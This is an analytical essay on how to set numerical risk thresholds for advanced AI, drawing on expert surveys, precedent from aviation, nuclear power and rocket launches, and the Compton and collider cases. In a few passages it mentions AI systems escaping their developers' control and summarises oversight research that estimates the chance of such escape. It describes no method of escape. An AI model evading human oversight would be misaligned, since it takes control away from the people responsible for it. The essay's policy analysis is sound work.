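# How to choose a risk threshold for advanced AI: expert judgement, industry precedent, cost-benefit analysis and revealed preferences

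## What is a risk threshold, and why does someone have to choose one for AI?

A risk threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm that a government or an organisation will accept. If the estimated risk of an activity exceeds the limit, the activity must stop or be made safer. Regulators apply such limits to nuclear power stations, aircraft, ships and rocket launches. In the past few years, researchers, governments and AI companies have begun to discuss whether the most capable AI models need them too, because they might help terrorists acquire a biological weapon, help criminals attack a power grid, or escape their developers' control.

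In this field, risk means how likely a harm is combined with how severe it would be. Anyone who releases a powerful model accepts some risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company whose release increases the risk of a malicious actor obtaining a biological weapon by 0.01%. Even if the company never calculated that figure, it accepted the risk on other people's behalf by releasing the model. Someone therefore chooses an acceptable level of risk whether or not there is a threshold. Setting a threshold means making that choice earlier and in writing, so that others can dispute it.

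### Risk, capability and compute

Debates about AI involve three sorts of threshold, and people often use the names loosely. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards, for example the ability to give someone usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. It is an attractive proxy for risk because developers can test what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate how many people it will harm. But how dangerous a given ability is depends largely on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

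A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider has heavier duties. Developers know how much computation a model will use before training starts. But computation is only a rough measure of a model's ability and an even rougher measure of its danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

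A company can use a risk threshold directly, by comparing its risk estimate with the threshold before each big decision. Most other industries work this way. A company or government can also use a risk threshold indirectly, to help set a capability threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will accept at most an added 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack, and that ten groups a year would attempt one with an AI model's help. To stay within the limit, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which testers expect the model to exceed that figure. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from using the model, it can raise the tenth group's chance by up to 1 in 1,000, so a more capable model becomes acceptable. The chain of assumptions connecting the model's abilities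 to the risk of an attack is called a "risk model". A complete risk model, covering every route to harm, is extremely hard to write for a technology with so many uses, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios.

### How large the risk is, and how large it may be

Most arguments about AI risk conflate how large the risk is, which is an estimate, with how large a risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement. Ordinary risk management handles these questions in separate stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes them as "risk analysis", which works out consequences and likelihood, and "risk evaluation", which compares the result with criteria set beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

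Even perfect measurement would not settle how much risk to accept. Suppose everyone agrees on all the facts about a model, including that it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. They could still disagree about whether to release it. One person would release it because of the medicines it may help to discover. Another would not, because the people who might die never agreed to the gamble and may see little of the benefit. A third would rather wait a year for a safer version.

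Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that deciding on an acceptable risk means choosing between alternatives. The choice depends on which alternatives, values and beliefs are considered, so no single number can express "acceptable risk" for a whole society. They thought the search for an objective method was hopeless and also harmful, because it can blind the searchers to the value judgements they are making.

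Even deciding how to handle uncertainty involves value judgements. If risk estimates are unreliable, a strict limit will block some safe models and a loose one will let through some unsafe ones. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider margin of safety where the harm is large and irreversible, which seems right, but how much wider it should be depends on which mistake we consider worse.

Fischhoff and colleagues recommend separating facts from values, but admit that a clear-cut separation is often impossible because what people value shapes which facts they look for. For example, an analyst who counts only deaths has already chosen to leave out injuries and lost freedoms. Measurement still matters in practice, because a limit is useless if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it.

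### Individual risk, societal risk and the F/N curve

Regulators commonly set separate limits for individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event kills many people.

On its own, a limit on individual risk cannot distinguish between scattered deaths and a single catastrophe. If eight billion people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, 8,000 are expected to die each year. The individual risk is the same whether 8,000 people die in separate accidents every year or 800,000 die in a single catastrophe once a century on average. Most people would not regard these as equally acceptable.

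An F/N curve is a graph with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N or more people on the vertical axis. Both axes usually increase by factors of ten. The curve never rises from left to right, because every event that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. An analyst draws one curve for the activity's estimated risk and another line for the limit. The activity passes only if its curve stays below the line everywhere, so a plant that is below the line at ten deaths but crosses it at 1,000 fails.

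The slope of the limit carries a moral position. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear regulator, which allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for accidents that kill 10 × N people (N here counts tens of deaths). The arithmetic runs as follows:

| Deaths in one accident | Allowed chance per year | Deaths × chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
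| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

An accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. (Koessler and colleagues describe this decrease as exponential, but the allowed frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths.) If the regulator had divided by N instead of N², the last column would stay constant, and one accident with 1,000 deaths would count the same as a hundred accidents with ten deaths each. The steeper line reflects a special aversion to large disasters. For AI, this choice of slope may matter more than any single point on the line, because the events people fear most are at the far right of the graph.

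### Two limits and the band between them

With a single limit, an activity just above it must stop, and the operator of one just below it has no reason to reduce the risk further. Many industries therefore use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Operators don't have to further reduce risk that is below the lower limit. Between the two, they may go ahead only if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

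The phrase goes back to the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and the usual test is whether the cost of a further precaution would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. An operator must therefore adopt a safety measure even if it costs somewhat more than it gains, and may refuse only if the cost far exceeds the benefit. Cost does not affect the upper limit, but inside the band it determines how much the operator must do.

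Supporters like ALARP because it keeps up the pressure to reduce risk. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find it vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. ALARP is one of the risk acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Others include using the best available technology or getting the consent of the people affected. A scheme with two limits still requires someone to choose a number for each.

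### A number means nothing without its scope

The meaning of a risk limit depends on which hazards it covers, as the rule for American rocket launches shows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million per launch for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release, and the blast wave at a distance. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) for all three hazards together.

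The old limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards added up to 90 in a million, close to the new combined limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the number in the rule more than tripled. Koessler and colleagues use the case to show that the fewer scenarios a threshold covers, the stricter its number has to be. The new rule still allows some launches that the old one didn't, such as one with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other risk. The FAA also began to state the limit to one significant figure, so 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000. The highest total risk a launch could carry without a waiver therefore rose by about two-thirds, from 90 to 149 in a million, mostly because of the rounding.

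The figure is an expected number of casualties, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person meets it, and so does a one in a million chance of hurting a hundred. This is one reason to want a separate provision for large accidents. The current Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* contain one, along with an individual limit of one in a million per launch. The collective limit for the public excludes people in aircraft, who are protected by a different test, and workers at neighbouring sites, whose own limit is twice as high. It also applies to each launch, with no annual limit. Ten launches at the limit add up to 0.001 expected casualties, and two hundred add up to 0.02.

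Some risks fall outside any threshold. When the FAA proposed separate limits for launch and re-entry, the firm ACTA objected that nobody would count the risk from spacecraft that fail in orbit and later fall to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed that this risk would go uncounted, since the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries.

Every one of these questions comes back for AI, usually in a harder form:

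- **Which harms?** Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harms that stem directly from the development, release or use of a model, including those that malicious users cause, and leaving out indirect effects such as lost jobs. They require at least that the harm would not have happened but for the model.
- **Whose model?** If ten companies may each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the world carries a chance of about 1 in 1,000.
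- **What period?** Twelve months suits the business year, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, and the harm would then arrive after the window had closed.
- **Where?** A nuclear regulator can draw a circle around a power station. AI companies serve users worldwide, so the limit probably has to cover the whole world.

The baseline is the hardest of these to set. Cyberattacks happened before AI and would continue without it, so it makes little sense to attribute all of them to a model. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk the model adds to a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues insist on expressing it in absolute terms, because percentages hide the size of the starting figure. A 5% increase in heart disease deaths would mean many more deaths than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths. Where AI creates an entirely new danger, such as a system that escapes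 control, there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

The baseline for measuring added risk could be a world without AI or the current world, including all the models already on the market. In the second case, a company might count its own earlier models as part of the baseline, or only those of its competitors. A baseline that rises with every release is a poor safeguard, because twenty models in a row could each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a total that nobody ever accepted. Counting models that competitors are about to release is worse, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. Koessler and colleagues point out this danger themselves.

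### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies publicly promised to set risk thresholds for their models. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) defines these as thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies agreed to explain how they had decided on the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published at the end of the summit, reports that 27 nations also agreed to work together on shared risk thresholds.

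The companies' promise is voluntary. Under it, a company can base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so it can keep the promise without stating how much harm it would accept. The promise requires companies to explain how they chose their thresholds but doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them.

### The case for and against

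Shortly after the summit, Koessler and colleagues argued that risk thresholds should be used alongside capability thresholds. Their main reason is that a risk threshold concerns what society cares about, so a company cannot satisfy it by controlling the wrong proxy. It also allows comparison across dangers, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately for cyberattacks and biological weapons may tolerate very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing. Fixing the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an inconvenient estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A regulator who sets the limit can also leave the choice of safeguards to companies, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly.

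However, the risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a motive to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty gives them plenty of room to do so. This weakens the point about motivated reasoning, because a company that can no longer adjust the limit may skew the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues would answer that companies can use outside assessors and regulators can check the figures, but regulators need considerable expertise to do that.

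Two further objections seem weaker. One is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to answer for all the consequences. This is a reason to define the threshold's scope carefully, much as the law already limits liability for distant effects. The other is that people will never agree on how to value lives or future generations. They may not, but companies implicitly answer those questions each time they release a model.

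Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise: companies should define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions until risk estimates improve. Ideally, they argue, regulators would define the risk thresholds, since they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. This is a sensible way to deal with poor estimates, but someone still has to choose a number, because a badly chosen risk threshold would lead to badly chosen capability thresholds.

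### Four ways to choose

Koessler and colleagues found that other industries set risk thresholds in three main ways: revealed preferences, copying, and cost-benefit analysis. Fischhoff and colleagues had earlier listed three different methods: professional judgment, in which technical experts devise the solution; "bootstrapping", which searches the past for precedents to guide new decisions; and formal analysis, which uses a theory-based procedure to calculate the best option.

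The lists fit together if bootstrapping is divided by the kind of precedent it uses, which can be an official decision about a limit or the behaviour of ordinary people who already run a risk. Cost-benefit analysis is a type of formal analysis. Expert judgement is missing from the newer list, although the paper containing that list recommends consulting experts when companies set capability thresholds.

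| Method | Koessler and colleagues | Fischhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | not on the list | professional judgment |
| Industry precedent | copying other industries | bootstrapping |
| Cost-benefit analysis | cost-benefit analysis | formal analysis |
| Revealed preferences | revealed preferences | bootstrapping |

Fischhoff and colleagues warned that every method favours particular interests and answers, so they called the choice of method a political decision about "who should rule and what should matter".

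To set a threshold by expert judgement, a regulator or company asks people who know the technology, informally or through a structured survey, what level of risk would be acceptable. The answers depend on the experts' values as well as their knowledge, and the people exposed to the risk may not share those values.

A regulator using **industry precedent** adopts a limit already in force elsewhere, as the FAA did when it based its first launch limits on those of the US Air Force. This works only if the earlier limit was a good one and the two activities are similar in the ways that matter.

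A cost-benefit analysis compares harms, benefits and the cost of precautions on a common scale, usually money, to find the risk limit that leaves society best off. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators who had done this systematically, but they think AI may require it, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

An analyst using **revealed preferences** estimates how much risk people already take in return for the benefits of an activity such as driving, and treats that level as evidence of how much they would accept from a new technology.

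## Can experts say how much AI risk is acceptable?

The most direct way to set a risk threshold is to ask people who understand the technology. AI companies do a version of this when their staff write capability thresholds, and a government could do it more formally with an expert panel.

Experts can estimate a risk, for example by saying that a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. They can also judge what risk is acceptable, such as by saying that nobody should release a model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year. Knowing how people make biological weapons helps a great deal with the estimate but much less with the judgement.

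### From a panel to a limit

The organiser first chooses the panel. Virologists, software engineers and counter-terrorism officers each know part of how an AI model could lead to an attack, so the mix of experts affects the answer.

The organiser then writes the question, which has to state the harm, its size, the period and the baseline to be useful for a threshold. Experts can give a limit if asked "What is the highest yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack killing at least 1,000 people that a government should allow?", but not if asked "How dangerous is AI?"

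The organiser can interview each expert alone, usually asking for the lowest and highest plausible values, then the best guess, and then probing the reasons. Another option is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to the most senior person on the panel. Sharing reasons also clears up disagreements that arise only because experts read the question differently.

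Next, the organiser combines the answers. In an invented example, five experts name the highest yearly chance of the attack above that they would accept: 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 490, some twenty times looser than the median, because it depends almost entirely on the expert who would accept 1 in 100. The geometric mean, which averages the powers of ten, is about 1 in 16,000. All three methods are standard, so the organiser's choice among them can change the limit more than replacing a panel member would.

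The last step is to turn the combined figure into a limit. If the experts named acceptable levels, a regulator can adopt the result, perhaps with a safety margin. If they only estimated risks, the regulator must get an acceptable level elsewhere. The estimates then help convert that level into a capability threshold, or check whether existing models already exceed it.

### The MIT-led Delphi study

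*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that a team led from MIT ran between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk and governance.

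The team divided AI risk into 24 categories, ranging from discrimination and fraud to weapons and the concentration of power. Experts rated only the categories they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category, experts split 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

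"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no measures against AI risks beyond their existing ones. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five categories with the highest average severity.

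| Category | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories reached at least 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

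These are averages of what people believe, and adding them up would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. The averages also hide sharp disagreement about how likely the catastrophic level is. For the mitigation scenario, the team deliberately kept the description brief, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

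The definition of catastrophe affects the results too. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. The top level also includes both a $100 billion loss and permanent authoritarian rule, which Saeri and colleagues concede might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. A regulator could hardly set one limit for such different outcomes.

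### Is a 10% chance of catastrophe "intolerable"?

Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks and would probably require mitigation. By the end of their paper, they write "most" instead of "many". The trade publication IDM repeated the claim almost word for word, and TechTarget wrote that in most industries, risk assessments that high would trigger intensive regulatory scrutiny.

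The experts on the panel did not judge how much risk is tolerable, and nobody asked them to. Saeri and colleagues describe their 10% line as a reference level for comparing categories, "not an objective threshold". For the word "intolerable", they cite two documents about American dams, one containing the Bureau of Reclamation's safety guidelines and the other explaining the Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines.

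If catastrophe means a million deaths, a limit from another industry strongly supports the claim that a 10% chance over five years is intolerable. That chance is about 2% a year. The Dutch nuclear rule described earlier divides the allowed chance by a hundred whenever the number of deaths grows tenfold. Extrapolated to an accident that kills a million people, it would allow a chance of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and 2% is about twenty trillion times higher. A more lenient rule, without the extra strictness for large disasters, would allow 1 in 10 billion, and 2% would still be 200 million times too high.

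But an expert could also have been thinking of a $100 billion loss with no deaths, which a limit on deaths does not cover. This seems a real possibility for categories such as false information. The comparison is also uneven in scope, because a dam-safety rule governs one dam with one owner, while the weapons and cyberattacks category covers what every government, criminal and AI company in the world might do. The claim therefore holds easily for mass deaths but remains unproven for the other kinds of catastrophe. It also relies on industry precedent, so it needs the same defence as any other argument of that kind.

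### The survey of 166 experts on thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about thresholds. They invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries. From mid-September to mid-October 2024, 166 of them rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"), with 0 as neutral. A parallel public consultation, which closed on 1 October, drew 45 participants.

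The respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56). They also wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46) and different kinds of harm to have different risk thresholds (1.22). They supported an upper limit for unacceptable risk (1.25) and a lower one for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), with ALARP applying in between (0.90). But a statement proposing exactly two tiers of risk threshold averaged only 0.02. Some respondents may have wanted more than two tiers, but the contrast also shows how much survey answers depend on wording.

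The respondents also rated all four methods of choosing a risk threshold:

| Basis for a risk threshold | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Expert opinions | 0.63 |
| Thresholds from other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| People's revealed preferences | −0.02 |

With about 130 answers per statement, the gaps between the top three methods are too small to rank them. An average of 0.6 lies between neutral and "somewhat agree", so the experts only weakly supported each of these methods, including the use of their own opinions.

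They had firmer views about who should set thresholds. They rejected leaving it to AI companies alone (−1.43) and disliked having companies set thresholds now and governments take over later (−1.03). They were somewhat against governments acting alone (−0.42) and neutral about governments and companies setting thresholds together (−0.03). They favoured a stakeholder panel with members from government, companies, academia, civil society and the groups affected (1.08). When asked whose input to seek, they ranked academic institutions first (1.43) and the public last (0.66). Some worried that members of the public would lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. Experts might be expected to favour expert input over public input, though they may still be right.

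Respondents disagreed most over whether some thresholds should use training compute. They were also divided over what should happen when a company exceeds a limit. They strongly agreed that the company should examine the model further before deploying it (average score 1.49), but their average score for a strict rule against deployment was 0.00, mainly because they did not trust current risk estimates.

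The survey had few respondents from the private sector, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its many statements about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable. They also did not ask respondents how much risk they would accept. The Delphi study therefore provides estimates of the danger, and the survey provides opinions about how to set a limit and who should set it, but neither provides a number for the limit.

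### Compton's "three in a million"

A few physicists did name acceptable levels for a risk to everyone. In the best-known case, scientists at Los Alamos in the 1940s asked whether an atomic bomb might start an unstoppable chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. An analysis by Konopinski and colleagues gave convincing reasons to think it would not.

The physicist Adrian Kent traced what became of the story in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). In 1959 *American Weekly* published the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the bomb project. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to go ahead with the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and calculations then put the chance slightly below that.

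Kent doubts that any such calculation existed. The Los Alamos report contains no probability of catastrophe, nor any results from which to calculate one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the theoretical work. Bethe answered through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large" as an estimate of the risk.

Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected an account that made him look reckless with the future of humanity. The evidence therefore suggests only that a leading scientist believed a three in a million chance of killing everyone was about the most he could accept to get the bomb during the war. Nothing indicates how he arrived at three rather than one or thirty. This is a poor precedent for expert judgement, because the expert invented both the limit and the estimate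 that fell just below it.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, and his colleagues applied the example to AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They propose the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. They call the Compton story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000, ten times the one Kent quotes. They also present it as an estimate of the risk, whereas in Buck's account it was first of all a limit.

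A Compton constant for AI would be an estimate of the risk, not a limit on it. Tegmark and colleagues add that the constant covers a single attempt at oversight, and that the chance of staying in control falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of getting through a hundred of them would be about 37%. A limit on the risk of each attempt would therefore have to come with a limit on how many attempts the world makes.

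### The collider reviews

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of exotic matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists, Busza and colleagues and Dar and colleagues, reviewed the danger, and both had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen.

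They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, producing collisions somewhat like those in the collider. If such collisions were likely to create killer strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. Busza and colleagues used its survival to calculate upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years of operation. Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode in a similar way.

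Dar and colleagues put the chance below 2 in 100 million, a bound they called "safe and stringent". Under less favourable assumptions, Busza and colleagues could only put it below about 1 in 10,000, and they wrote in the first version of their paper that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent converts the physicists' risk bounds into expected deaths. With about six billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 10,000 chance amounts to 600,000. No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kent argues that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad, because societies are usually averse to large losses. He therefore objects to the physicists treating the bounds alone as sufficient reassurance, though he adds that these are upper bounds and the true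 risk may well be zero.

They also misinterpreted their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is fifty million ten-year runs, over which their upper bound implies one expected catastrophe. The leader of the review panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Busza and colleagues responded better to Kent's criticism. They refined the calculation, removed the reassuring phrases, and wrote that they "do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". By then, as Kent understands it, the US government had already authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the first version.

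Kent derives his own limit from British policy on radioactive waste. Under that policy, a risk of killing roughly five people is unacceptable if its chance exceeds one in a million a year. Killing six billion people is about a billion times worse, so the limit should be about a billion times lower, or 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If future generations count as much as people alive today, the loss might be another ten million times larger, and the limit would fall to 1 in 10²² a year.

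Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser standard called the "asteroid test". It holds that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the yearly chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity, which is perhaps one in a billion. Kent replies that one danger does not justify adding another. He argues that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes. He admits that many thoughtful people find the asteroid test reasonable.

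| Level described as acceptable | Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, first version | 1 in 10,000 over ten years | 600,000 |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in 1 million for the bomb tests | 18,000 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in 1 billion per year | 6 per year |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ per year | 0.000006 per year |
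| Kent, counting future generations | 1 in 10²² per year | less than a trillionth per year |

Kent suspects that the first row reflects confusion rather than a considered view. The other limits still differ by a factor of roughly 10¹⁶. The people who proposed them all thought these particular catastrophes extremely unlikely, and their views of the physics were similar. Their disagreement was about how to weigh a small chance of losing everything, which expertise in physics does not settle.

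### What experts add

The case for asking experts is strongest where there are no data. Nobody can count past AI catastrophes, but a panel can at least gather what specialists know about how one might happen. Asking experts is also fast. Saeri and colleagues completed their three rounds in three months, while a regulator could wait years for accident statistics. And only specialists have the technical knowledge to answer some questions, such as which step in making a weapon is the hardest and whether a model helps with it.

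Experts have no comparable advantage on values. As the NRC summarises it, the 1980 guide by Fischhoff and colleagues lists several features that make acceptable-risk problems difficult, including value issues, unpredictable human behaviour, and uncertainty about how far to trust the conclusions of any decision process. Technical training helps little with these. Professional judgment also tends to hide them, because the expert who devises a solution settles the facts and the values together, and outsiders see only the result.

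The best reply is to have experts estimate the risk and let a government or a mixed panel decide how much of it to accept. Busza and colleagues ended up with this division when they dropped their claims about safety. As Fischhoff and colleagues warned, the split is never clean. A survey that puts a $100 billion loss on the same level as a million deaths looks technical, but whoever set those levels made a value judgement. When such judgements are visible, others can challenge them.

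### Interests and the choice of panel

Conflicts of interest worried respondents to the survey on thresholds more than almost anything else. They agreed that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44). Private-sector respondents were slightly against using compute thresholds to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also much less keen on notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33 for everyone else). Self-interest could explain these differences, but so could company insiders' greater knowledge of the rules' drawbacks, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two.

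Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes an experiment, and involving experts with no stake in it. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), also described a role for a devil's advocate, who searches for flaws in the case for safety. Scientists need one because in everyday research they often dismiss ideas that have a 1% chance of being right, and that chance is alarmingly high when the idea is that they are wrong about the end of the world.

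The people who know most about a new AI model usually work for the company that built it, which would be a problem for an outside panel. A sensible arrangement is for company staff to supply evidence and answer questions while outsiders make the estimates. But outsiders have interests too, and those whose careers depend on AI being dangerous have a reason to find danger.

That concern applies to the Delphi study because some of its panel members nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people asked only about their own field may exaggerate its dangers. The panel was also 79% European or North American. When every expert could choose three top concerns from all 24 categories, overreliance on AI came eighth, although the specialists had ranked it twentieth for severity. A different panel could well produce a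 different ranking. Organisers can reduce the problem by reweighting answers to balance the panel, or by asking a second panel the same question and publishing both results.

### Disagreement and rare events

When experts disagree widely, a single combined figure can give a false impression of agreement. Delphi rounds help if the disagreement comes from misunderstandings or from evidence that only some experts had seen, but much less if it comes from values. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disputes about who is exposed to a risk, which are largely factual and could be resolved by better evidence, from disputes about who is responsible for it, which are largely moral. They suggest "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together on their disagreement in a structured way. If experts still disagree, a regulator can publish the range of their estimates and set the limit near the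 cautious end. That choice is a value judgement, and the regulator should make it openly.

Poor calibration is harder to fix. An expert is well calibrated if the events she rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panelists were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy on past questions. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, against more than 20% for the worst categories in the Delphi study. Much of that gap is probably due to definitions, because the tournaments set a far higher bar for a catastrophe, 800 million deaths in one case. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms,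 but that is a large error when setting a threshold.

One reply is to score the forecasters and give more weight to those who do well. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If nothing happens, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 90% scores 0.81, so a few dozen questions are enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones. This method fails for rare events. If nothing happens, a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 scores a millionth and one who said 1 in a million scores a trillionth. Both scores are almost perfect, and it would take thousands of similar cases to tell the two forecasters apart.

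Organisers can get around part of this by splitting the question. They can break the chance of a biological attack into how many groups will try, how many of them will get past a model's safeguards, and how much the model raises each group's chance of success. Some of these parts involve more frequent events or things researchers can test in a laboratory, so forecasters can build up a record on them. Splitting also shows where the experts disagree. But it doesn't remove their errors, and if the panel overestimates each of the three parts by a factor of three, the product is 27 times too high. Skill at forecasting common events also may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

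## What risks do other industries accept, and can AI copy their limits?

A regulator who doubts that any panel can name an acceptable level of risk can adopt one from another industry. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have worked under numerical limits for decades, and people who want a limit for AI often start with those limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) illustrates the argument with an imagined case in which Boeing's head of safety tells you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

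A one-in-ten risk can be compared with aircraft safety without any calculation. But to write a limit, a regulator has to know which number aircraft must meet and how it was derived.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

Under the American aviation rules that Koessler and colleagues cite, the probability of any failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of non-stop flying, so no manufacturer can check the figure with test flights.

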